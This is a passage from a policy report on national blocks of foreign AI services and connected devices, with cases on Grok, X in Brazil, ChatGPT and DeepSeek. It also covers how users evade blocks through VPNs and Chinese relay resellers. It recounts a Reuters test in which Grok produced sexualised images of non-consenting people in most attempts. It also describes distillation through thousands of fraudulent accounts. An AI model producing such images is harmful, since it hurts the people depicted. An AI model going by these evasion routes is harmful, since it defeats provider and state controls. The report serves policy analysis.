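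Neither block did much to restrict access to Grok. Its account on X went on answering users, and one of its replies described the Malaysian measure as a lightweight DNS block that people could get around by using a VPN or changing a setting. Grok is available as a standalone app and website, as a chatbot inside X, and as a public X account that replies to posts. Internet providers can easily block the website, but they can hardly block the chatbot or the account without blocking X itself, and none of the three governments went that far.

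X nevertheless tightened its rules on 14 January, three days after the Malaysian block. It extended restrictions on sexualised images of real people to every form of Grok and to paying subscribers. It also promised to geoblock such images where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

The blocks explain at most part of why the companies restricted Grok. The companies told the Canadian regulator that they first restricted Grok's public account on 8 January, before any country had blocked it. By 11 January, after only a warning from an Indian ministry, X had promised to comply with Indian law and had blocked about 3,500 items there, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. The British and Indian markets probably mattered more to X than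 the Malaysian one.

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after X announced the new restrictions, and kept the ban in place for five days. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that the telecommunications regulator cut off access within 24 hours of the government's request.

Each government restored access on the basis of promises from xAI or X. In the Philippines, xAI pledged to disable image-manipulation features that could produce deepfakes and to exclude pornography entirely. The country's cybercrime agency made a stronger claim, saying the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X's representatives. The communications minister had told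 parliament that the regulator had received 17 complaints and that X had given assurances that nobody could misuse Grok for sexual content, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February. In a letter to the communications ministry, X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and incident-response procedures, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

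The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia differed in whether they checked X's safeguards before lifting their blocks on Grok. A senior Philippine official said that his agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, in remarks quoted in ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), but he did not say how it had checked them. The Malaysian regulator relied on X's word. In its statement, in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator said that X "has confirmed" the measures, and the Daily Tribune (2026) noted that the regulator did not specify what they were. The regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings against X. Indonesia said its restoration of access was conditional, promised to verify each measure afterwards and kept the option of blocking Grok again.

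In the most informative public test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. On 27 and 28 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, it complied with 29 of 43. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results do not rule out a geoblock that worked in the Philippines or Malaysia. But according to the Philippine agency, xAI's pledge covered the whole platform, and if so, xAI did not keep it.

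Reuters noted that Grok's public account had stopped producing the same flood of images. The non-profit AI Forensics, whose figures the Canadian regulator cites, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled around the turn of the year and in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a think tank's mid-January analysis, which found that nudity or sexual activity still dominated the user-generated content it looked at. Both findings could be right if the restrictions worked best where the public could see the results.

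Canada never blocked Grok. Its privacy commissioner cannot issue binding orders, and he asked for that power in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026). X told his office that its measures had cut violations by about half, without giving a baseline. The companies refused his recommendation to suspend the image tool until they could prove the safeguards worked, but agreed to an annual independent third-party audit and quarterly statistical reports. On paper, this is better evidence than any of the three governments that blocked Grok announced it would get, though the commitments came in June, five months after the scandal.

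RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that Southeast Asian countries should go beyond national bans and act together. X would have lost more by refusing a joint demand for test results than by refusing three separate requests for assurances. The dispute continued into November 2026, when two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies for avoiding safeguards when they launched the tool (The Star, *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

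### X in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court won a much harder fight when it suspended X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block the accounts of people under investigation, and X refused. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, dismissed the staff and withdrew its legal representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). On 30 August Moraes suspended X nationwide until it met three conditions, listed in PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X*: obeying the court's orders, paying its fines and appointing a representative. Citino's *Libertà di espressione o “libertà di aggressione”?* (2024) notes that a panel of the court backed him unanimously.

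Moraes also tried to prevent circumvention. He first ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their Brazilian stores, but withdrew that order the same day after an outcry. He kept a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for any person or company that used a VPN to reach X. The fine was unusual because it exposed users themselves to penalties, and critics considered it disproportionate to anything an ordinary reader of X had done.

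Moraes also put pressure on Starlink, a satellite internet provider that belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX. He treated Starlink and X as parts of one business group and froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's fines. As an internet provider, Starlink was also under orders to block X. On 1 September it told the telecommunications regulator that it would not do so until the court released its money. Two days later it blocked X, while still calling the freeze illegal. The regulator had warned that Starlink, which had more than 200,000 Brazilian customers, could lose its licence.

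On 11 September Moraes ordered 18.35 million reais transferred from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink to the treasury, then released the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). About 11 million reais came from Starlink. Two banks confirmed the payment to the court the next day, according to Showmetech's *X is released in Brazil; understand how it will work*. The court had thus collected a large fine from X, which had no staff in Brazil.

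On 18 September X worked again for many Brazilians because the company had started sending its traffic through Cloudflare. Internet providers could not block the new addresses without also cutting off other Cloudflare customers, including banks. X said the return was inadvertent. Cloudflare helped the regulator separate X's traffic from the rest, and the block took effect again. Moraes fined X another 10 million reais for the two days it was back online, plus 300,000 for the time it had gone without a representative.

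By the end of the month X had named a representative and blocked the accounts. The fines, including the money transferred from the frozen accounts, came to 28.65 million reais, or roughly $5 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days, and full service was expected within 24 hours, according to Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024). Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reported that Moraes acted after the company and Musk agreed to comply with Brazilian legal orders.

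The money in X's frozen accounts covered the first fines without X's consent. But the court could not itself block a user's account on X or appoint X's representative, so it needed the company to act, and the block put pressure on X to do so. Brazil was X's biggest market in Latin America, as Sahmkow (2024) reports, and each week of suspension cost it advertising and drove users to rivals. X could have met Moraes's demands at any time, and its losses grew until it did.

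Few agent operators would be as exposed as X, which had an established audience in Brazil and a sister company with customers, a licence and cash there. The operator of an agent that has just gained its first thousand Brazilian users has none of these.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023 without a network block. On 31 March its data protection authority, the Garante, announced an urgent order that OpenAI stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

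When Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, the company could not run the service there without that data, so it geoblocked the country within a day and refunded Italian subscribers. Many Italians turned to VPNs. Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot used an OpenAI model, stayed available because the order and the geoblock covered only ChatGPT. A state that wants to restrict a model would have to deal with every product built on it.

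In April the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans refuse the use of their data for training, and a screen asking Italian users to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante welcomed the changes but still wanted a real age check, since a child could falsely confirm their age.

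OpenAI could meet the demands fairly easily. It did not have to retrain a model or remove anything from one, and the new notice and form were useful in the rest of Europe, where other regulators were starting to ask the same questions. European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT while the Italian suspension was still in force. The Italian market itself seems to have mattered little to OpenAI. The Garante later fined the company €15 million, which it challenged in court. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which would put that revenue below €1 million.

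### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

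The Garante's order took the same form as the one that had prompted OpenAI to act, but DeepSeek denied being bound by it. The app's removal made the chatbot harder to find, but it did not stop existing users from using the app or affect DeepSeek's website. Anyone could also use the model elsewhere, because DeepSeek had published its weights and American companies soon offered it on their own servers. This hardly undermined the Garante's purpose of protecting Italians' data, because an American host does not send their messages to China, but it would defeat a regulator that objected to what the model itself did.

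South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek similar questions at the end of January. DeepSeek appointed a representative in Korea and admitted it had launched without enough regard for Korean law. It followed the commission's advice and suspended new downloads from the Korean app stores on 15 February. The measure was mild because existing users kept the app and the website stayed open.

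The commission then examined the app's traffic and reported in April that DeepSeek had been sending personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the text people typed, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending that text on 10 April, and the commission told it to have the firm delete the text it had already received. DeepSeek published a privacy policy for Korea and let users keep their messages out of training, and its app returned to the stores on 28 April.

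The Italian and Korean cases differed in several ways, and it is unclear from the record which differences mattered. Italy banned the processing two days after its first question, whereas Korea gave DeepSeek a chance to cooperate. Accepting EU law in Italy would also have meant accepting it in the other 26 member states, with fines based on worldwide turnover, so DeepSeek had much more to lose by agreeing there. It cooperated with Italy's competition regulator, which asked for less. By early 2026 the regulator had closed a case about the chatbot's false answers after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings.

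### Why some operators gave in

The table leaves out DeepSeek's refusal in Italy and lists the cases in which access returned after the operator made concessions.

| Case | Days until access returned | What the operator conceded | How the state could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 28 | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age question | Anyone could see the changes |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | 39 | Blocked accounts, paid fines, representative | The court could confirm each item |
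| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | 72 | Korean privacy policy, opt-out, end to transfers of users' text | The regulator inspected the app's traffic |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | 5 | Promise to disable image manipulation | Officials said they had checked |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | 12 | Assurance that safeguards were in place | The regulator relied on X's confirmation |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | 22 | Letter setting out planned measures | The ministry promised to check later |

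In these cases, how completely a country blocked a service does little to explain whether the company complied. South Korea's measure left every existing user connected, yet DeepSeek still changed its practices. Russia's attempt to block Telegram was far more aggressive than any measure in the table, but Telegram never handed over its encryption keys.

How much each company was asked to give up explains more. OpenAI had to write a notice and add a form. Telegram would have had to give up the privacy it was selling, and it had no Russian office or bank account that the state could use to put pressure on it. X objected strongly to Brazil's demands and gave in only after the court blocked it, froze accounts and threatened a sister company.

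The operator's other interests also affect how it responds. OpenAI was thinking of the whole European market, and X had a good deal to lose in Brazil. An operator that earns little in a country and has no plans there can leave, as the suicide forum's provider largely left Britain. Its departure may be enough for a government that wants only to protect its own residents.

Every operator in the table is a well-known company with investors, staff and a reputation. These cases therefore can't show how often a block would change the behavior of the small operators Swire calls "mice", which can reopen under another name.

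The last column of the table illustrates a further difficulty with AI, which is that a model's behaviour is hard to check. A court can see whether X has named a representative, and anyone can read a privacy notice. Whether Grok still undresses people in photographs is harder to establish, because it depends on how the model responds to countless possible requests, and its responses may change with the next update or the user's country. Reuters needed 98 prompts to get a rough idea. An agent would be harder still to check, because a tester would have to watch what it does on other companies' websites over many steps. A government that lifts a block in exchange for better behaviour needs its own testers inside the country, who use ordinary accounts and keep testing after access returns.

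## How many users get round a block?

No government publishes a count of the people who reach a blocked AI service by another route, such as a VPN. Researchers estimate the number indirectly, from what people search for after a block, how their writing changes, and how much traffic passes through servers that hide users' locations. People who rely on a service for their work seem to get back to it, or to something about as good, fairly quickly. Researchers know much less about casual users, many of whom probably switch to a similar service or give up. Even with a good count, a government could not tell how much a block achieves, because some users do far more harm than others.

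### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

OpenAI geoblocked Italy in 2023 with a day's warning, while neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could use them as a comparison. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares 1,786 users of GitHub in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, before and after the ban. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and it records the time of every public action.

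Their best-known result is that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the ban cut that chance by 1.2 percentage points from its normal level of about 2.4%. Only about 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so roughly a dozen fewer people published a release each day. Broader measures, such as total activity on the site, showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly for users who listed no organisation.

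The same paper looks for signs of circumvention. On the Monday after the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a Google index from 0 to 100, and they rose by an average of 21 points over the working week. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a free network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points, which are easier to detect, hardly changed.

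Kreitmeir and Raschky note that the extra searches faded within days, which they take as a sign that Italians had found a way back to ChatGPT. That is plausible, but people also stop searching when they give up or move to another chatbot. The index measures interest relative to a country's other searches, so it doesn't show how many people searched, and the two economists had no daily data on VPN use itself.

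*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the paper a year later. It covered a larger sample of more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. The drop of a half did not reappear. Experienced developers (those who had opened their accounts before 2017) showed no systematic change in overall output, though they closed somewhat fewer bug reports and other open issues. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. For two business days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. This is probably because ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and beginners had trouble spotting them.

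The ban might have had little effect on experienced developers for several reasons. It covered only ChatGPT, so GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Programmers could also use a VPN, although many employers prohibit them on work computers. Kreitmeir and Raschky doubt that skill at getting round the ban explains the difference between the two groups, because experienced users who had kept using ChatGPT should have closed as many issues as before.

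The Italian case is therefore weak evidence of how many people got round the ban. It is better evidence that they had little need to, since a developer who lost ChatGPT on Friday could switch to a rival on Monday without breaking any rule.

### Blocking one site or many

Studies of online piracy have measured this kind of switching more directly. In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the best-known source of pirated films and music. The courts added 19 more sites in late 2013 and 53 in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses the browsing records of a panel of British consumers to compare people who had relied on the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

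Blocking only The Pirate Bay did not increase the use of legal services. Its users went to other piracy sites or to VPN services. After each of the two larger rounds of blocking, former users of the blocked sites spent more time on legal subscription services such as Netflix. The 2014 round raised their use of these services by 7 to 12% and brought in some new paying subscribers.

Effort probably explains the difference. Someone who loses one site can find another in a minute, but someone who loses dozens at once has to search for longer and may find a subscription less trouble. They can still get a VPN, but the larger blocks worked because many people did not think free films were worth the effort.

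*Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), an earlier working paper on the 2014 round, found that visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90%, but total piracy among the people affected fell by only 22%. Visits to unblocked piracy sites did not rise, so the two figures imply that the 53 blocked sites had accounted for only about a quarter of these people's piracy. The research centre at Carnegie Mellon University behind this work received money from the American film studios' trade association, which had an interest in the results, although the finding that a single block achieved nothing was not one the studios would have wanted.

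Blocking one AI agent looks a lot like blocking The Pirate Bay. If Chile blocked the Singaporean shopping agent, the woman in Santiago could install another one the same evening. To reduce use of a whole type of agent, a government would have to block the close substitutes together, and a longer list brings more mistakes like those of Italy's Piracy Shield. The piracy studies suggest that blocking works better when a lawful service does the same job. Most people who want a cheap flight will accept any agent that finds one, so blocking the agents that break the rules might move these users to agents that comply. Someone who wants an agent to commit fraud has no lawful substitute.

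### Scientists in barred countries

Italy's ban lasted four weeks. Other countries have had no lawful access to ChatGPT since its launch because OpenAI does not serve them. In the early months, a user needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account. China, Russia and Iran were not permitted countries, and the Chinese government also restricts the use of ChatGPT.

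Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether the block kept scientists from using ChatGPT. They could not see who had an account, so they looked for ChatGPT's style in preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Its clues included words such as "delve" and "intricate". On abstracts it had not seen, the classifier was right about 97% of the time for biology and medicine and 94% for arXiv, a repository mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science.

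The researchers then ran the classifier on about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine and 106,000 from arXiv. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT use in roughly 12.6% of all new preprints, including 22.3% of those from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access.

The paper's summary gives the gap in use between barred and permitted countries as "7.7%", which almost certainly means 7.7 percentage points rather than a relative difference, such as 13% against 12%. The figure matches a result of 0.077 in one of the paper's regressions for biology and medicine, which assigns each preprint to the country of its last author, usually the senior scientist. Under the paper's main definition, which counts a preprint as barred only if none of its authors had lawful access, the gap is 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv. These estimates cover the period from ChatGPT's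 launch to March 2024.

In the first ten weeks, before Google announced a competitor, Bao and colleagues found no significant gap between barred and other countries in biology and medicine. On arXiv, measured use was two to three percentage points lower in barred countries, depending on how the paper assigned preprints to countries. Most of that difference is probably error, because the classifier's false-positive rate was already 1.7 percentage points lower for barred countries before ChatGPT existed. The restriction may have slowed scientists down for a few months, but the evidence for this is thin.

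Over 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and the rest of the world. Chinese scientists have a strong reason to want help with English, and they might have used ChatGPT even more if OpenAI had let them. To address this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again about two points higher where OpenAI barred access. But Chinese preprints presumably dominate the barred group here too, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the restriction from other factors particular to Chinese science.

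The classifier also cannot identify which chatbot a scientist used. The first major Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public on 31 August 2023, and some of the later text may have come from it or its competitors. But Ernie Bot cannot explain the gap that already existed that August. The safest conclusion is that a geoblock did not keep Chinese scientists away from ChatGPT. The paper's title states that scientists use ChatGPT more where it is prohibited, which is true of the data, but the data do not show that prohibition made them use it more.

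Scientists are also better at finding workarounds than most people, and have more to gain. An experiment in China by Chen and Yang (2019), described by Kreitmeir and Raschky, suggests how people behave when they have less to gain. The researchers gave randomly chosen internet users a tool for reaching blocked websites. The tool alone did not make people want more uncensored information, and they changed their habits only when the researchers also encouraged them to read it.

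Demand for VPNs can rise quickly when a government blocks a service people already enjoy. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that China's sudden ban on Instagram pushed many users to take up VPNs, which also gave them access to sites that China had blocked for years. Blocking a popular AI agent could have the same effect. People who install a VPN to keep using a harmless shopping agent can then reach every other service the government has blocked.

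### The relay market

Since 2023, getting round the restrictions in China has become a business. Resellers called relay services forward users' requests to an AI model and hide where the users are. A relay holds a pool of accounts with the American provider and issues its own access keys to customers, so the provider sees only the relay. Customers don't need a foreign phone number or a VPN.

The largest count of these relays comes from a study the security firm Team Cymru published in September 2026. News reports gave the number as either 10,800 or 80,000, both from this study. The researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their count later passed 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). The study counted servers, each of which may have a single customer or hundreds.

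Most of the traffic in a sample of 100 of the servers came from China, according to *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026). Some groups of servers were being used to get round regional bans, while others appeared to be used to copy the models. Cimpanu adds that companies commonly use the same kind of server for ordinary purposes, such as saving money on repeated requests, so running one does not prove that its owner is breaking any rules.

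Getting round a block is also cheap. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found relays that sold access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. Markovic reports that the people who supply accounts to relays get them by exploiting promotional offers and possibly by stealing passwords or access keys. Such low prices undermine a common argument for imperfect blocks, that they make the forbidden service costly or awkward enough to put off casual users.

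Relay customers also give up privacy, because the relay's operator can read everything that passes through it. Tom's Hardware points out that developers who use a relay may be sending their company's source code to a stranger with no duty to protect it.

To close these routes, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using Claude in September 2025, and it has since made its customer verification progressively stricter. According to Tom's Hardware, Qian, the researcher behind the ChinaTalk investigation, found that each new control gave rise to a market in ways to evade it. The controls therefore did not end unauthorised access, but they may have reduced it. There is no good count of Chinese users before and after each change.

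Cutting off the relays' own servers would also be hard, because they are spread across many hosting companies. Team Cymru found the first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A government therefore could not cut off most relays by pressuring two or three of these companies. The software is more concentrated. Nearly all of these relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer, but thousands of people have already copied the newer one.

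Who uses the relays is in dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (2026). They describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, so the user can get round a block without spending extra time or effort.

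ChinaTalk argues that descriptions like Anthropic's misread the market, because a handful of AI companies are a small part of a much larger trade that serves ordinary Chinese developers and advertises in public. Team Cymru's data do not show which view is right. In one group of 304 relays in the United States, Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong upload about 14 terabytes in eight days. That is about 3.5 gigabytes per address, far more text than anyone could type, so most of it must have come from software. Team Cymru could not read the requests, so the software could have been doing large-scale copying or could just have been coding agents, which send long files back to the model at every step.

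The US government and the American companies have the strongest interest in stopping relays, but many of the sellers are in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days reselling access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers are easy for Chinese officials to find, since they advertise openly and take payment in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. It is very hard for an American court to act against them.

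The Chinese authorities have their own objections to relays. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned developers about leaks and backdoors in them, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. Two weeks later China News Service ran the headline *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (AI relays face a clean-up "storm"). The ministry's notice was security advice, far short of a campaign of arrests. Whatever the clean-up involved, Team Cymru was still finding thousands of relays in late August, some on servers in the United States, and Feldman's article about open advertising appeared in November.

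China is a special case because its government and the American companies want different things. The companies want to keep Chinese users out, while the Chinese ministry's stated concern is the security of Chinese data. The three US agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knows about the copying of American models. A government that blocked a foreign agent for its own reasons would be better placed to stop resellers, because they would need to advertise to its residents and collect their money. It could prosecute a reseller with an office in its capital, but it would have much more trouble with one that ran everything from abroad.

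### What a 90% block achieves

Suppose a country blocks a foreign agent with one million users, and the block stops 900,000 of them. If every user did the same amount of harm, the block would cut total harm by 90%.

Suppose instead that all the harm comes from the most determined 1%, or 10,000 people, who use the agent for fraud. They have more reason than anyone else to get round the block. If they all do so, they are among the 100,000 who remain, so the block stops 900,000 people who were doing nothing wrong, and total harm does not fall.

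Most real cases lie in between. Say the determined 1% cause half of the harm and the other 990,000 users cause the rest in equal shares. The determined users all get round the block, so their half of the harm continues. The block stops 900,000 of the others, and the remaining 90,000, or one in eleven, go on causing about 4.5% of the original total. Harm falls by about 45%. In general, if the determined 1% cause a share *s* of the harm, the block removes (1 − *s*) × 10/11 of the total harm.

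| Share of harm caused by the most determined 1% | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|
| 1% (everyone does equal harm) | 90% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

The calculation assumes that everyone in the determined group gets through, which is too pessimistic if some of them don't bother or lack the skill. Its other assumptions make the block look more effective than it is. It assumes the 900,000 who stop do no further harm, but the Italian and piracy studies suggest that many would move to a similar service. If every user does equal harm and a quarter of those who stop switch to an agent that is just as bad, the fall in harm shrinks from 90% to 67.5%. The calculation also assumes that the remaining users do no more harm than before. A person can watch only so many pirated films, but someone who runs an agent can start a hundred copies of it, so a few remaining users could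 make up for many who left.

Anthropic's figures on distillation give a rough idea of how concentrated use can be. Three companies accounted for 16 million exchanges, averaging more than 600 per fraudulent account. A measure that kept out thousands of Chinese students and hobbyists but missed those three companies would have done little to prevent copying.

How well a leaky block works depends on the kind of harm a government wants to prevent. Italy's data protection authority was worried about what OpenAI did with the data of everyone who used ChatGPT. That harm is spread fairly evenly across users, so a leaky block removes most of it, and the people who get round the block expose mainly their own data. The same goes for an agent that gives poor financial advice or hides its fees. Fraud, hacking and the production of abuse images are different, because a small number of people do most of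 the damage and the victims had no say in whether to use the agent.

A regulator will rarely know which row of the table applies. Internet providers can count the people who stop visiting a site, but they cannot see what the others do there. The operator can see how much each account does, as Anthropic did when it counted exchanges, and a regulator with power over the operator could ask for those records. When users come through a relay, the operator's records show only the relay's accounts, and the reseller holds the details of who did what.

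## What do the rules for connected devices show?

Connected devices, such as electricity meters, cameras, drones and most new cars, exchange data with servers that their makers often keep abroad. A foreign company can use those servers to change what a device does long after selling it, which makes connected devices the closest precedent for an AI agent run from another country. Governments can control the devices through the mobile networks they join, the approval they need before sale and the software updates they receive afterwards. They can also ban imports of a device, and people can't use a VPN to get around that ban as they can to reach a blocked chatbot.

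### SIM cards and local networks

A car or a remote meter usually connects through a mobile network, which identifies it by its SIM. The number stored on the SIM starts with a code for the country that issued it, so a Turkish network can recognise a Romanian SIM as soon as the device tries to connect. A traveller with a foreign SIM roams for a few days, but IoT For All, a trade website, notes that a meter or a building alarm does so for its whole working life. Manufacturers like this "permanent roaming" because they can fit the same SIM to every unit at the factory and deal with one phone company.

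Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria ban permanent roaming, according to Eseye's *IoT Explained*, and rules in China, India, Saudi Arabia and several other countries have much the same effect. Govan's *Unlocking Connectivity in Turkey* gives a 90-day limit on roaming in Turkey, Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates. These accounts come from companies that sell compliant SIMs, and they don't agree on everything. 1oT's *Navigating the roaming restrictions* describes roaming in the Emirates as legal under certain conditions, and India's telecoms regulator proposed a six-month limit in 2024. Eseye and Govan agree that such limits are spreading.

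A government can enforce a limit like this through a few licensed networks, and a device that overstays may lose its connection permanently. Suppliers have mostly looked for ways to comply. Kasujee's *Restrictions on permanent roaming are forcing IoT providers to rethink multi-country connectivity* lists as options SIMs that carry a local operator's number, SIMs that can switch to a local operator remotely, and network equipment inside the country. 1oT offers to supply foreign companies with a Turkish SIM profile, which spares them the paperwork they would face if they entered Turkey alone. These efforts are good evidence that suppliers take the limits seriously, though they don't show how many devices still roam illegally.

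Turkey has applied the same principle to eSIMs, which users download to a phone instead of inserting a card. According to Lyca Mobile's *eSIM Ban in Turkey*, the telecoms regulator has blocked the websites and apps of several foreign sellers, and only providers with a Turkish licence or a Turkish partner network may operate. People in Turkey can't install a new profile or buy more data from a blocked seller, but a profile they activated earlier may keep working. Lyca Mobile sells a permitted alternative, so it has an interest in making the ban sound strict.

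When a device has a local SIM, the government has a licensed domestic company that can identify the device and disconnect it. But a meter with a Turkish SIM can still send readings to a foreign server and take commands from it, unless separate data storage rules prevent this. A camera on home Wi-Fi doesn't need a SIM.

### Who may sell a connected car

The American rule on connected vehicles, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, focuses on who controls the company behind the device. BIS's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) argues that China and Russia can compel companies under their jurisdiction to work with their security services. Either government could then use a car's parts and software to collect data about Americans or manipulate the car remotely.

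The rule covers the system a car uses to communicate with the outside world and the software that lets it drive itself. BIS also considered covering operating systems, driver-assistance systems and battery management, but dropped them, partly because commenters wanted a narrower rule. From model year 2027, manufacturers may not sell cars with Chinese or Russian software in these systems, and a ban on hardware follows in model year 2030. A company under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if it builds them there (BIS, 2025). Importers and manufacturers must certify each year that they comply. Anyone affected by the rule can apply for an exemption, which BIS calls a specific authorisation.

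BIS has reached opposite decisions on two companies with the same Chinese parent, Geely. Volvo Cars announced in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation after talks about its governance, technology and data security (Ars Technica, *Volvo gets US approval to bypass Chinese connected-car ban*). In June, Polestar announced that BIS had refused it one. *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* (Mannes and Shepardson) reports that Polestar will stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027, although Volvo builds the Polestar 3 in South Carolina. The department did not immediately explain the refusal, so outsiders can't tell what Volvo offered that Polestar did not. In a letter of 1 June, Rep. Debbie Dingell's office (2026) objected to Volvo's authorisation because of the carmaker's significant Chinese ties.

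Polestar did not appeal. Only 6% of its first-quarter sales came from the United States, against 78% from Europe, so it had less to lose by leaving than Volvo would have had. Operators of AI services likewise had little reason to give in to blocks in countries where they did little business. But unlike users of a blocked AI service, hardly any of Polestar's American customers will keep buying from it abroad, because they would have to import a car illegally when they could buy another brand.

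The rule also applies to American companies. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) listed the car among those affected in December. In June, BIS set up a registry of suppliers whose products any carmaker may use, to reduce the number of such requests (Akin, *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule*, 2026).

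China, by contrast, will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). A carmaker that sells in both countries may therefore have to build into its cars for China the kind of remote link that BIS fears in America.

### Approval for drones, routers and robots

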